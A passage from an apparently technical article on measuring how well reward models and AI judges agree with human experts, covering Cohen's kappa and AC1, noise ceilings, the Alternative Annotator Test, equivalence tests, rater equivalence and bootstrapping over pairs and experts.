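Correcting for chance still doesn't change the ranking of models that never declare a tie, as long as they choose left and right equally often. It can change the ranking when models declare ties at different rates. An AI judge that declared a tie on 40% of pairs and matched this expert on 62% would have a higher raw score than the reward model's 60%, but a slightly lower Cohen's kappa (0.42 against 0.43).

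Experts also differ in how often they declare ties, with rates from 0% to 25.7% among the painting experts. If one expert never declares a tie and another does so on a quarter of pairs, they can agree on at most 75% of pairs, and their kappa can't exceed 0.60 even if they never prefer opposite paintings.

### Tests that nearly every answer passes

Some evaluations ask whether an answer meets a criterion, and most answers do. *High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) describes a paradox in such data, where two judges can agree on almost every item and still have a kappa near zero. The first two rows below are invented, and the third uses an example from Gwet.

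| Test | Both pass | Both fail | Split | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, 100 answers | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mostly passes, 100 answers | 88 | 2 | 10 | 90% | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Gwet's example, 125 items | 118 | 0 | 7 | 94.4% | −0.02 | 0.94 |

In the second row, the splits are even, so each judge passes 93% of the answers. Two people who guessed at that rate would match on 87%, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. In an extreme case, *Translation, contextual adaptation, and preliminary evaluation of INCRESE-Norwegian Young* reports a kappa of 0.00 despite 98.8% agreement between repeated codings of whether a storyteller had difficulty seeing.

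The low kappa partly reflects how rarely the judges agreed on failures. In the second test, when one judge failed an answer, the other also failed it only 29% of the time. In Gwet's example, the judges failed seven items between them and never the same one. These judges may be good at recognizing failures, but the data provide almost no evidence of it.

Correcting for chance agreement can reverse the verdict here. A model that passes every answer in the second test is useless, but raw agreement scores it above an expert because it matches each judge 93% of the time, more often than the judges match each other. After the correction it scores below an expert, with a kappa of 0 compared with 0.23 between the judges.

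*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* distinguishes absolute measures of agreement, such as the raw percentage, from relative ones, such as kappa. A patient needs the raw percentage to know how likely a second doctor is to give the same verdict, but a developer checking whether a model can separate good answers from bad ones needs to look at the failures. Reporting agreement on passes and failures separately serves both purposes better than a single coefficient.

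### The dispute over AC1

AC1 avoids the paradox because its chance agreement falls as the labels become more lopsided. The strongest evidence for it comes from Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen, and the researchers knew the correct answers. They assembled the judgments into 384 sessions, each with 100 items rated by two people, and estimated how many matches came from lucky guesses. They subtracted those matches from the observed agreement and called the result true reliability.

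| Measure | Average value | Variation in true reliability explained |
|---|---|---|
| True reliability | 0.56 | |
| Raw agreement | 0.69 | 84% |
| AC1 | 0.60 | 72% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.24 | 31% |

In sessions where 99% of items had the same answer, kappa averaged 0.04, although true reliability was 0.56. Kappa assumes that people guess on every item, which they evidently don't. But the bars in this experiment had correct answers, which many preferences lack. True reliability here also measures how often judges agree without luck, not whether they can recognize the rare failures.

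Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object to AC1's formula for chance agreement, 2q(1 − q). If two judges each choose X at rate q and their choices are unrelated, this is the probability that they disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. In one of their examples, each judge says yes 90% of the time and they agree on 80% of cases, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76. Vach and Gerke also dispute Gwet's claim that AC1 is less biased, because he measured bias against a true value defined by AC1's own assumptions.

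These objections rule out AC1 for detecting reward models that rely on a shortcut. The model that passes every answer has an AC1 of 0.92, higher than the 0.89 between the two judges. In the length example, with choices labeled longer and shorter, the rule that always picks the longer answer scores highest at 0.60, followed by the second model at 0.59 and the expert-trained model at 0.48.

AC1 has no advantage over kappa for shuffled pairs. Shuffling makes left and right equally common, which implies under AC1's formula that someone guessed on every pair. Both measures then equal 2A − 1, where A is the observed agreement rate.

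### Verbal labels

Evaluators often describe kappa values in words using a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their cutoffs were arbitrary. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* lists them beside a version by the statistician Douglas Altman. The last column below converts the cutoffs to raw agreement on shuffled pairs.

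| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman | Agreement on shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor | 50% to 60% |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Fair | 60% to 70% |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate | 70% to 80% |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Good | 80% to 90% |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect | Very good | 90% to 100% |

Landis and Koch's labels for kappa don't account for the noise ceiling. The best possible model for TASTE would match one designer on about 66% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.32. This counts as "fair" agreement on their scale, although no model could do better. On a test where experts nearly always agree, a model with a "substantial" kappa of 0.65 could still be far below the ceiling.

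The label for the level of agreement also depends on the coefficient. The HealthBench physicians' agreement rate and pass rate imply a kappa of about 0.36 and an AC1 of about 0.65, so agreement on the same verdicts would be "fair" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. Vach and Gerke advise against using this scale of labels for AC1 at all.

### Dividing one kappa by another

Some people also divide the model's kappa by the experts' kappa and read the result as a percentage of the ceiling. This repeats the mistake of treating expert–expert agreement as the highest possible score, and correcting for chance makes the error larger.

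For shuffled pairs, the earlier limits on the single-expert ceiling take a simpler form when written as kappas:

experts' kappa ≤ best model's kappa ≤ √(experts' kappa)

If the experts' kappa is 0.25, the best model could reach 0.50, or 200% of the supposed ceiling. The calculation for two cases already discussed is:

| | Ten-pair example | Trained model in TASTE |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' kappa | 0.20 | 0.15 |
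| Model's kappa against one expert | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Model's kappa divided by experts' | 200% | 76% |
| Best possible model's kappa | At most 0.45 | About 0.32 |
| Model's kappa divided by best possible | At least 89% | 36% |

The 76% for TASTE compares the model with a typical designer. The 36% measures how far the model has moved from guessing (50%) toward the single-expert ceiling (66%). Dividing the raw percentages instead (55.8% by 66%) would give 85%, which is higher because it includes the 50% that anyone could score by tossing a coin.

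The ratio is unreliable when experts barely agree, even as a comparison with a colleague. If the experts' kappa were 0.05 instead of 0.15, a difference of five percentage points in raw agreement, the same TASTE model would score 232% instead of 76%. The difference between the model's kappa and the experts' kappa is steadier, and on shuffled pairs it is twice the difference in raw agreement.

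## Is the model as good as one expert, or as several?

In the ten-pair example, the model matched the panel's majority on 90% of pairs, while two experts matched each other on 60%. That 30-point gap exaggerates the model's advantage because the two figures use different reference labels. A fair comparison uses the same pairs and the same reference label for the model and the expert, and leaves the expert's own vote out of that label. The model then leads by 10 points.

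Resnick and colleagues warn against this mismatch and cite a study that compared how often a model matched the majority of all raters with how often one person matched another. The majority is easier to match. Suppose that, for every pair of answers, 80% of experts prefer the same one. An expert then matches one colleague 68% of the time but matches the majority of three colleagues 74% of the time. If an evaluator compared a model's 74% against the majority with the experts' 68% against each other, a model exactly as good as one expert would appear six points better.

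### Leaving out one expert at a time

The leave-one-expert-out procedure avoids the mismatch:

1. Set aside one expert's choices.
2. For each pair that this expert judged, take the majority choice of the other experts.
3. Score the expert against that majority, counting half a point when the others are evenly split.
4. Score the model on the same pairs against the same majority.
5. Repeat for every expert, then average the expert scores and the model scores.

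In the ten-pair example, only two experts remain each time:

| Expert left out | Expert's score | Model's score | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% | 0 points |
| 2 | 55% | 75% | 20 points |
| 3 | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Average | 60% | 70% | 10 points |

The separate rows matter because an average can hide large differences between experts. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) gives the example of a model that scores 70 on an exam where three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60 but outscores only one of the three people.

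### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon and colleagues turned the leave-one-out comparison into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. They designed it for language models that label data or judge answers, but it uses only the model's choices, so it works equally well for a reward model.

The test starts by removing one expert and comparing that expert with the model on each item. The expert and the model each get an alignment score, which is the share of the remaining experts who gave the same answer. Suppose the removed expert chose X, the model chose Y, and of the other four experts, three chose Y and one chose X. The expert scores 0.25 and the model scores 0.75, so the model wins the item. If the scores are equal, both get credit.

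The model's advantage probability is the share of items on which it scores at least as high as the removed expert. The expert's advantage probability is the share on which the expert scores at least as high as the model. Ties count for both, so the two figures usually add up to more than 1. In the ten-pair example, the model's advantage probability against expert 2 is 0.9 and the expert's is 0.7.

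Next comes a significance test. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model can be a sensible replacement even if it is slightly worse, because it costs much less. They therefore subtract an allowance, ε (epsilon), from the expert's advantage probability. They suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The test statistic is

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

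where d is the expert's advantage probability minus the model's, s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences, and n is the number of items. The model beats the expert if t is low enough to rule out a true difference of ε or more. The test needs at least 30 items per expert, and Calderon and colleagues find that 50 to 100 are usually enough.

A panel of m experts requires m tests, and the more tests there are, the more likely the model is to win one by luck. The tests also overlap, because each expert helps to form the reference label for the others. Calderon and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position i with

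(i / m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

For three experts, the thresholds are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027, applied to the p-values from smallest to largest. The largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as a win, and so do all smaller ones. With p-values of 0.004, 0.020 and 0.026, the model beats all three experts, even though 0.020 is above its threshold of 0.018.

The winning rate is the share of experts the model beats. The model passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

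Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets and six language models of 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two of the models could not process images, so they skipped two datasets. These are the results when the prompts contained no worked examples:

| Task | Annotators | ε | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
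| Rating summaries (SummEval) | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Judging emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| Rating the quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Scoring features of skin lesions | 6 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Finding narrative frames in climate articles | 4 skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Naming the relation between two words | 8 crowd workers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
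| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| Star ratings in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Describing abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |

The models passed in only 2 of 18 attempts against experts, despite the larger allowance. The tasks also differed, so expertise may not explain the low pass rate.

MT-Bench is the closest of these to a reward model test, because its experts chose the better of two answers or declared a tie. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority on 68% of items but beat none of the three experts. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o was a worse judge than they were, because each expert judged only about 82 items. Most items also had just two judges, so the "remaining experts" were usually one person.

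Prompting also changed some verdicts. Adding four example ratings to the prompt raised GPT-4o mini's average winning rate on SummEval from 0 to 0.77. Experts had given 89% of the summaries the top score for factual consistency, while most models gave the top score to about 30%. The examples helped the models use the scale as the experts did. Choosing between two answers avoids this mismatch because it doesn't require a rating scale.

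A model can also pass overall despite being weak in some areas. On the skin lesions, every model passed on color features, but the models did poorly on shape. An evaluator whose pairs cover several kinds of question could test each kind separately and apply the correction across all the tests.

For evaluators with only one expert, Calderon and colleagues suggest using that expert's choices as the reference labels and testing whether the model matches them better than crowd workers do. This helps developers, who often have to choose between a model and more crowd labels. But if the crowd workers are careless, almost any model will look good.

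### How a worse model can pass

The test is easier to interpret when there are only two answers. If the model and the removed expert choose the same answer, they tie. If they differ, the one whose answer matches the majority of the other experts wins, and they tie if the other experts are evenly split. The difference between the two advantage probabilities therefore equals the difference between the two leave-one-expert-out scores. For expert 2, both differences are 20 points (0.9 − 0.7, and 75% − 55%). With an ε of 0.2, a model can pass while scoring almost 20 points below the experts.

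Suppose again that 80% of experts prefer the same answer on every pair. Each expert picks the more popular answer 80% of the time, but a weak model picks it only 60% of the time. With a panel of three, an expert's leave-one-expert-out score is 68% and the model's is 56%. On 500 pairs, a typical result would be

t = (0.12 − 0.20) / 0.024 = −3.3

This gives a p-value of about 0.0004, so the model would usually pass. If the popular answer is also the correct one, the model makes twice as many errors as the experts it is meant to replace.

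The same model would normally fail with the crowd-worker allowance of 0.1, because its 12-point shortfall exceeds 10 points. The allowance is largest for experts because their time costs the most, so the test is most lenient on expert tasks, where judgment may matter most.

When experts barely agree, even a coin flip can pass the test. In TASTE, a designer matched the majority of the other four on 60.2% of pairs, and a coin flip would match it on 50%. That 10.2-point gap is well within an ε of 0.2, so on the 480 pairs for one criterion, the coin would usually be counted as beating a typical designer. Calderon and colleagues advise using an ε below 0.1 when agreement is low, which would narrowly exclude the coin.

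The choice of ε largely decides whether a model passes. When Calderon and colleagues varied ε, nearly every model they tried passed on nearly every dataset when it was above 0.3, and nearly every one failed when it was below 0.05. Reporting the difference with its margin of error lets readers apply their own ε.

A model can also pass because the labels are lopsided. Calderon and colleagues note that a model that gave every summary the top score for consistency would pass, because it would tie with the experts on at least 89% of items. They correct for this by giving more weight to items whose majority label is rarer. Shuffling the answers between left and right prevents the problem for those two labels, but a model that always picks the longer answer could still benefit if experts usually prefer longer answers. The evaluator can label the choices "longer" and "shorter" and apply the same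 weighting.

Calderon and colleagues also recommend ranking models by their average advantage probability, but this works poorly when three experts judge each pair. The model loses to a removed expert only if all three experts chose the other answer, so its choices on pairs that split the panel don't affect the average. In the ten-pair example, a model that switched to the minority's side on all six split pairs would keep its average advantage probability of 0.9, but its average match with the experts would fall from 70% to 50%.

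*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) relied on this measure alone because its 288 annotators each judged only ten pairs, too few for separate tests. In that situation, the average difference between the two advantage probabilities would be more informative because it does count the split pairs.

### Replacing one vote on each pair

Large preference datasets often have this problem, with many annotators each contributing a few judgments. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) propose a version that doesn't require knowing who gave each label. The team includes all three creators of the original test, so their revision isn't an independent criticism.

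The new test works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and three human labels for each.
2. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the three labels.
3. Replace one of the three labels on each item with the model's and calculate alpha again.
4. Subtract the first alpha from the second and add an allowance of 0.1 × (1 − human alpha).
5. Repeat several hundred times. The model passes if the result is above zero in more than 95% of the rounds.

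The allowance shrinks as human agreement rises. On shuffled pairs, alpha is 2A − 1, where A is expert–expert agreement, and the model takes part in two of the three comparisons within each panel. If M is the model's average agreement with one expert, a model can pass with enough data only if

A − M < 0.15 × (1 − A)

In the example where 80% of experts prefer the same answer, A is 68%, so the model can fall short by at most 4.8 points. The weak model falls short by 12 points, so it would fail.

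Omar and colleagues compared the tests in simulations with known correct answers, where they could make a model more or less accurate than the people. With 200 items, the new test passed 98% of the better models and fewer than 5% of the worse ones. When they tuned all the tests to pass the same small share of worse models, the new test passed more of the better ones than the original test did. Real images with known labels gave a similar result. Of nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

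They then tested 18 language models on 20 datasets. With their standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. On MultiPref, one of the few preference datasets with reasonable agreement, human alpha was 0.28, and replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33.

The new test becomes unreliable when people barely agree. In the simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2, which corresponds to 60% agreement on shuffled pairs. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs fell below that threshold. The TASTE designers also fall below it, at 57.6%, while the designers studied by Peng and colleagues narrowly meet it, at 62.4%.

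A model can also pass while representing the views of only one group. In another simulation, a larger and a smaller group held different views, and a model that followed the larger group usually passed. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test within each group, which requires at least three labels per item from every group.

### A non-significant difference is not equivalence

Williams's index, from 1976, divides a new rater's average agreement with a panel by the panel members' average agreement with each other. A value of 1 means that the new rater agrees with the panel as well as a typical member does. The index is 1.17 for the model in the ten-pair example (70/60) and 0.97 for the trained network in TASTE (55.8/57.6), where flipping a coin would score 0.87.

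In radiology, Nancy Obuchowski and colleagues developed tests of interchangeability, which measure how much less often two readings of a case would agree if a new method replaced one of the readers. For a reward model, this drop is expert–expert agreement minus the model's agreement with an expert. The model is interchangeable with an expert if the confidence interval for the drop lies entirely below a limit chosen in advance, such as five percentage points.

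This differs from looking for a significant difference and finding none. In the invented results below, two experts judge every pair and the model replaces one of them:

| | Small test | Large test |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 50 | 5,000 |
| Agreement between the experts | 68% | 68% |
| Agreement between the model and an expert | 60% | 66% |
| Model's shortfall, with 95% interval | 8 points (−9 to 25) | 2 points (0.4 to 3.6) |
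| Significant difference? | No | Yes |
| Shortfall shown to be under 5 points? | No | Yes |

The small test finds no significant difference, but the model could be 25 points worse than an expert. The large test shows that the model is worse, but by less than five points. An evaluator who treated a non-significant result as proof of equality would accept the wrong model, and could make any model pass by testing it on few enough pairs. Accepting a model whenever the confidence interval for Williams's index includes 1 is the same mistake.

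Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The common version uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the model lowers agreement by more than a set margin, and one to rule out that it raises agreement by more than that. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Krippendorff's alpha. They replaced the people in a group with GPT-4o mini one at a time, and compared the average alpha of the mixed groups with the all-human group's alpha. They based the margin on how much alpha differed between two separate groups of people.

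| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Rating films | Rating the truth of political statements |
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by GPT-4o mini | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Average margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Larger of the two p-values | 0.004 | 0.155 |

GPT-4o mini passed the equivalence test on MovieLens and failed it on PolitiFact. He and colleagues suggest that the model lacked the knowledge and reasoning needed for fact-checking, but their results give little support for this. On PolitiFact, alpha was almost the same with and without the model. The margin varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.030, and no model can pass when the margin is close to zero. Failing an equivalence test also doesn't prove that there is a difference.

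The PolitiFact test was also not sensitive enough to distinguish good judges from bad ones. Random labels lowered alpha by only 0.008, well inside the average margin, because one person in 43 has little influence on the group's agreement. He and colleagues show that this influence shrinks in proportion as the group grows, so the test is more sensitive with smaller panels.

Their p-value formula also wrongly treats each round of resampling as a separate observation. On MovieLens, the p-values tended to fall as the number of rounds rose, even though more rounds add no human judgments and so shouldn't make the evidence look stronger. The tests described by Omar and Calderon and their colleagues avoid this problem.

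Equivalence is also the wrong goal for most reward models, because a model can fail an equivalence test by agreeing with the experts too well. If 80% of experts prefer the same answer on every pair, a panel of three has an alpha of 0.36. Replacing one expert with the best possible model raises it to 0.52, and an equivalence test with a narrow margin would reject that model. Omar and colleagues therefore use a non-inferiority test, which checks only that the model isn't worse by more than the allowance. Equivalence makes more sense when the aim is to imitate the spread of human opinion.

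*PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) reports such a rise in agreement. For each pair of recorded conversations between an AI agent and a simulated customer, three people each chose the better one. The researchers had instructed the agent to behave better in one of the two, which gave them their own label. When that label replaced one of the three people's choices, alpha rose from 0.383 to 0.496. On shuffled pairs, this rise means that the label matched a person about 8.5 percentage points more often than people matched each other.

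Most of the advantage that Chang and colleagues report for their label over individual people came from the choice of pairs. They conclude that the label captures the consensus more consistently than individuals do, but two AI judges had already removed the pairs whose labels they disagreed with. Before that filtering, alpha rose only from 0.350 to 0.372.

### How many experts is a model worth?

Resnick and colleagues define rater equivalence as the smallest number of experts whose combined vote scores as well as the model. To find it, they hold back one expert's choice on each pair as the reference label, then score the combined vote of one, two, three or more of the other experts against it. They average the scores over many random divisions of the panel to get a power curve, which shows how the score rises with the number of voters.

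If 80% of experts prefer the same answer on every pair, the power curve for majority votes is:

| Experts voting | Match with a further expert |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68% |
| 3 | 74% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 7 | 78% |
| 11 | 79% |
| No limit | 80% |

A model that matches a further expert 75% of the time performs as well as a panel of between three and five experts. Resnick and colleagues draw straight lines between the scores for whole numbers of voters. A fourth vote adds nothing when a coin toss settles ties, so the model falls between four and five experts, at about 4.5. This is equivalent to a panel that uses five experts on about half the pairs and four on the rest.

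The curve flattens as it approaches the single-expert ceiling. Raising a model's score from 68% to 74% increases its rater equivalence from one expert to three, but going from 78% to 79% increases it from seven to more than ten. A small error in a strong model's score can therefore change its rater equivalence by several experts. A model at the ceiling has infinite rater equivalence, because no panel of any size would score higher.

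A model can also be worth less than one expert. The trained network in TASTE agreed with a designer on 55.8% of pairs, while designers agreed with each other on 57.6% and a coin toss would agree on 50%. The network is therefore worth about 0.76 of a designer, meaning it agrees with designers about as often as a process that asks one designer on 76% of the pairs and tosses a coin on the others.

The network matched the majority of five designers on 61.1% of pairs, and five designers voting together match a sixth about 61% of the time. These figures don't show that the network is as good as five designers voting together, because the first uses a majority as the reference label and the second uses one person.

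The size of the panel limits how many experts a model can be shown to match. One expert has to supply the reference label, so an evaluator with a panel of three can show only that a model is worth at least two experts, and with a panel of five, at least four. The method also measures a model's worth in experts who vote independently. Three experts who discuss a case may do better than three who vote separately, and Resnick and colleagues leave such panels out of their analysis.

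### Why poorly combined votes flatter the model

Rater equivalence compares the model with a panel of experts and a method of combining their votes. A poor method lowers the power curve, so it takes more experts to match the model's score, which makes the model look better than it is.

When an evaluator scores choices on shuffled pairs by accuracy, the majority vote is the best way to combine anonymous votes. Better methods need more information, such as which experts are most reliable. The risk of combining votes badly is greater when the evaluator scores the forecasts implied by a reward model's score gaps, using the same penalty as in training, because the evaluator must then convert the experts' votes into probabilities too.

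An obvious way to forecast the next expert's vote is to use the share of votes so far, which Resnick and colleagues call the frequency combiner. After one vote for X, it forecasts that the next expert is almost certain to choose X. But if 80% of experts prefer the same answer, the next expert will agree with the first only 68% of the time. A forecast of 99% then has an average penalty of 1.48, compared with 0.69 for forecasting 50% on every pair and 0.63 for the correct forecast of 68%.

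Resnick and colleagues' alternative, the Anonymous Bayesian Combiner, learns these forecasts from the rest of the dataset. For example, if the votes so far are two for X and one for Y, it calculates how often the next person chose X on other pairs with the same pattern of votes, and uses that percentage as its forecast. Resnick and colleagues prove that, with enough data, no other way of combining anonymous votes gets a better expected score under this penalty.

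One of their case studies shows how much the method matters. In an online game, people saw pairs of images from the discussion site Reddit and chose the one they preferred. Resnick and colleagues treated Reddit's own vote totals as a simple model that predicts the image with more net upvotes, and converted each prediction into a forecast of about 58%. They then compared these forecasts with the combined votes of the game's players:

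| Method of combining players' votes | Rater equivalence of Reddit's vote totals |
|---|---|
| Anonymous Bayesian Combiner | 2.39 |
| Frequency combiner | 11.41 |

Both rows use the same vote totals and players' choices. With the better method, Reddit's totals, often based on hundreds or thousands of votes, are less informative about a person's preference than a poll of three people. The worse method makes them seem more informative than a poll of 11 people.

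Poorly scaled forecasts from the model have the opposite effect. In another case study, a classifier estimated the probability that a rater would call a Wikipedia comment a personal attack. The classifier was worth 4.24 raters with its original probabilities and 7.63 after Resnick and colleagues rescaled them to match the observed frequencies. A reward model trained on crowd workers' judgments may likewise rank answers well but forecast experts' choices too confidently. Rescaling its score gaps on a separate set of expert choices would give a fairer estimate of its worth without changing which answer it scores higher in any pair.

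## How precisely can a small panel fix the ceiling?

An evaluator estimates a noise ceiling from a sample of pairs and a sample of experts. Judging more pairs reduces only the error from sampling pairs. With a panel of three, the error from sampling experts can be large no matter how many pairs they judge.

Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, works out the error of an average over data that form a table, such as film ratings with a row for each viewer and a column for each film. If R experts each judge the same N pairs, the variance of a model's average match with them is

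E/R + P/N + I/(R × N)

where E is the variance between experts, P is the variance between pairs, and I is the remaining variation in how a particular expert judges a particular pair. As N grows, the last two terms shrink toward zero, but E/R stays the same. A ceiling calculated from the same votes has the same problem.

### One unusual expert

Suppose five experts judge the same 200 pairs. Experts 1 to 4 agree with each other on 76% of pairs, but expert 5 agrees with each of them on only 56%. The model matches each expert on 74% of pairs, perhaps because it reflects some of expert 5's tastes and some of the others'.

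| Panel | Expert–expert agreement | Leave-one-expert-out average | Upper limit on the single-expert ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 68% | 74% | 80% |
| Without expert 5 | 76% | 82% | 86% |
| Without any one of the others | 66% | 72% | 78% |

The last column uses the inequality from the section on ceilings. The leave-one-expert-out averages are lower estimates and rest on the assumption that the experts' departures from the popular answer are unrelated.

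Including expert 5 lowers the leave-one-expert-out average by eight points. About five of these points come from expert 5's own score of 57%. The remaining three come from the other experts' scores, which fall from 82% to 79% because expert 5's votes make the majority less reliable. The model's 74% equals the lower estimate for the full panel but is eight points below the lower estimate without expert 5.

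Removing expert 5 as an outlier raises the ceiling by excluding someone for disagreeing. The full panel represents the profession well if one in five members judges like expert 5, but the panel without expert 5 is closer if only one in fifty does. A panel of five is too small to show which is true, because even if the share is one in five, about a third of five-person panels would include nobody like expert 5.

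An expert who disagrees with the rest of the panel may also have good reasons. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners marked the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 overall, but it was 0.75 on two of the three questions and −0.34 on the third, where some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing a decisive section of the law. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 points out of 10, while the other two gave 6 to 8. The grading rules don't cover this case, so both ways of marking are defensible.

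Twenty-two of the 26 AI judges scored the disputed answers in or near the lenient range, and none consistently scored them in the strict range. The panel would have agreed far more without the strict examiner, and most of the AI judges would have looked close to the experts on that question. If the panel had had two strict examiners and one lenient one, those same judges would have disagreed with the majority.

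### A bootstrap for pairs and experts

A bootstrap estimates error by drawing new samples from the data already collected. For a ceiling, it has to resample both the pairs and the experts:

1. Draw 200 pairs at random from the 200, allowing repeats.
2. Separately draw five experts from the five, allowing repeats.
3. Keep the chosen experts' votes on the chosen pairs. If an expert comes up twice and a pair three times, that vote counts six times, as *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains.
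4. Recalculate the ceiling and the model's score, then subtract the ceiling from the score.
5. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Step 4 has to exclude comparisons between copies of the same expert, because copies always agree and would inflate the ceiling. Schütt and colleagues similarly exclude comparisons between copies of the same image when their bootstrap draws it twice. The evaluator also has to discard the rare resample that contains only one expert.

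In the example, the model is six points below the upper limit of 80%. Taking that limit as the ceiling, the intervals for the difference are roughly:

| What the evaluator resamples | Model minus ceiling, 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Pairs only | −8.5 to −3.5 points |
| Experts only | −12 to +7 points |
| Both | −15 to +7 points |

The first interval suggests that the model is clearly below the ceiling, but the last one doesn't settle whether it is. About a third of the resamples omit expert 5, which puts the ceiling near 86%. Others include expert 5 two or three times, which puts it between about 67% and 75%. Ten times as many pairs would cut the first interval to about a third of its width but leave the second unchanged.

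A panel of three fixes the ceiling less precisely. With experts 1, 2 and 5, the ceiling is 75%. Dropping expert 5 raises it to 86%, while dropping expert 1 or expert 2 lowers it to 67%. With a million pairs, we could estimate all three figures precisely, but we still wouldn't know which is closest to the ceiling for the whole profession.

Treating the 1,000 votes as independent observations is the worst method, because it divides the variance between experts by 1,000 instead of 5. Owen calculates that in a dataset of 100 million Netflix ratings, this mistake would understate the variance due to films by a factor of about 56,000.

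Resampling both pairs and experts isn't exact either. Owen cites a proof from 2000 that no bootstrap can be exact for this kind of table. Owen and Eckles (2011), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, show that the two-way version counts the variation labeled I three times, so in a large table it can overstate the total variance by up to a factor of three. Schütt and colleagues remove the excess by combining three bootstrap variances:

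corrected variance = 2 × (experts only + pairs only) − both

Small panels introduce an error in the other direction. Resampling five experts captures only four-fifths of the variance between experts, and resampling three captures two-thirds. The usual 95% range can also make a result look too certain, because a model that beats the ceiling estimate for each of the five experts will beat it in every resample of those experts. Schütt and colleagues instead multiply the corrected standard error by a value from the t distribution, with degrees of freedom one less than the number of experts or pairs, whichever is smaller. With five experts, the multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96.

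For the example, that gives a standard error of about 6 points and an interval of about ±17, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 63% to 97%. This range is only a rough guide, because the t distribution assumes symmetrical errors and one unusual expert makes them lopsided. In Schütt and colleagues' simulations, the corrected method was accurate with at least 20 people and 40 images, but few expert panels have 20 members.

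Resampling only the experts would also be a mistake. In another of their simulations, two models were equally good across 1,000 images, but each experiment used only a small sample of them. Tests that didn't account for which images were sampled wrongly found a difference between the models in up to 60% of experiments with 40 people.

### Pairs that share a prompt

Many benchmarks build several pairs from one prompt. The 480 pairs for each criterion in TASTE came from 80 prompts, with four designs per prompt. If a model misjudges one design, it may get all three pairs that include it wrong. Evaluators should therefore resample whole prompts in step 1, keeping each prompt's answers and pairs together.

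If the model's results on two pairs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, using six pairs per prompt doubles the variance (1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2), so the 480 pairs contain about as much information as 240 unrelated ones. *LeMat-Synth* (2025) deals with the same problem when comparing AI judges with a human annotator. Each judge rated descriptions of materials taken from 19 or 20 scientific papers. The bootstrap resamples whole papers because resampling individual materials would overstate the precision of the agreement figures.

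### Unstable scores and steadier rankings

Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, tested whether AI models can tell when an agent should act and when it should check with the user first. Three computer science students each labeled 156 scenarios with one of four responses: act, ask for permission, ask for missing information, or refuse. They weren't domain experts, but the results show how much a score can depend on a single annotator. The table gives the agreement of five of the ten models with each student:

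| Annotator | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65.4% | 60.4% | 56.2% | 58.3% | 48.5% |
| B | 57.3% | 52.7% | 51.2% | 45.8% | 39.2% |
| C | 78.8% | 77.9% | 72.8% | 64.9% | 59.2% |

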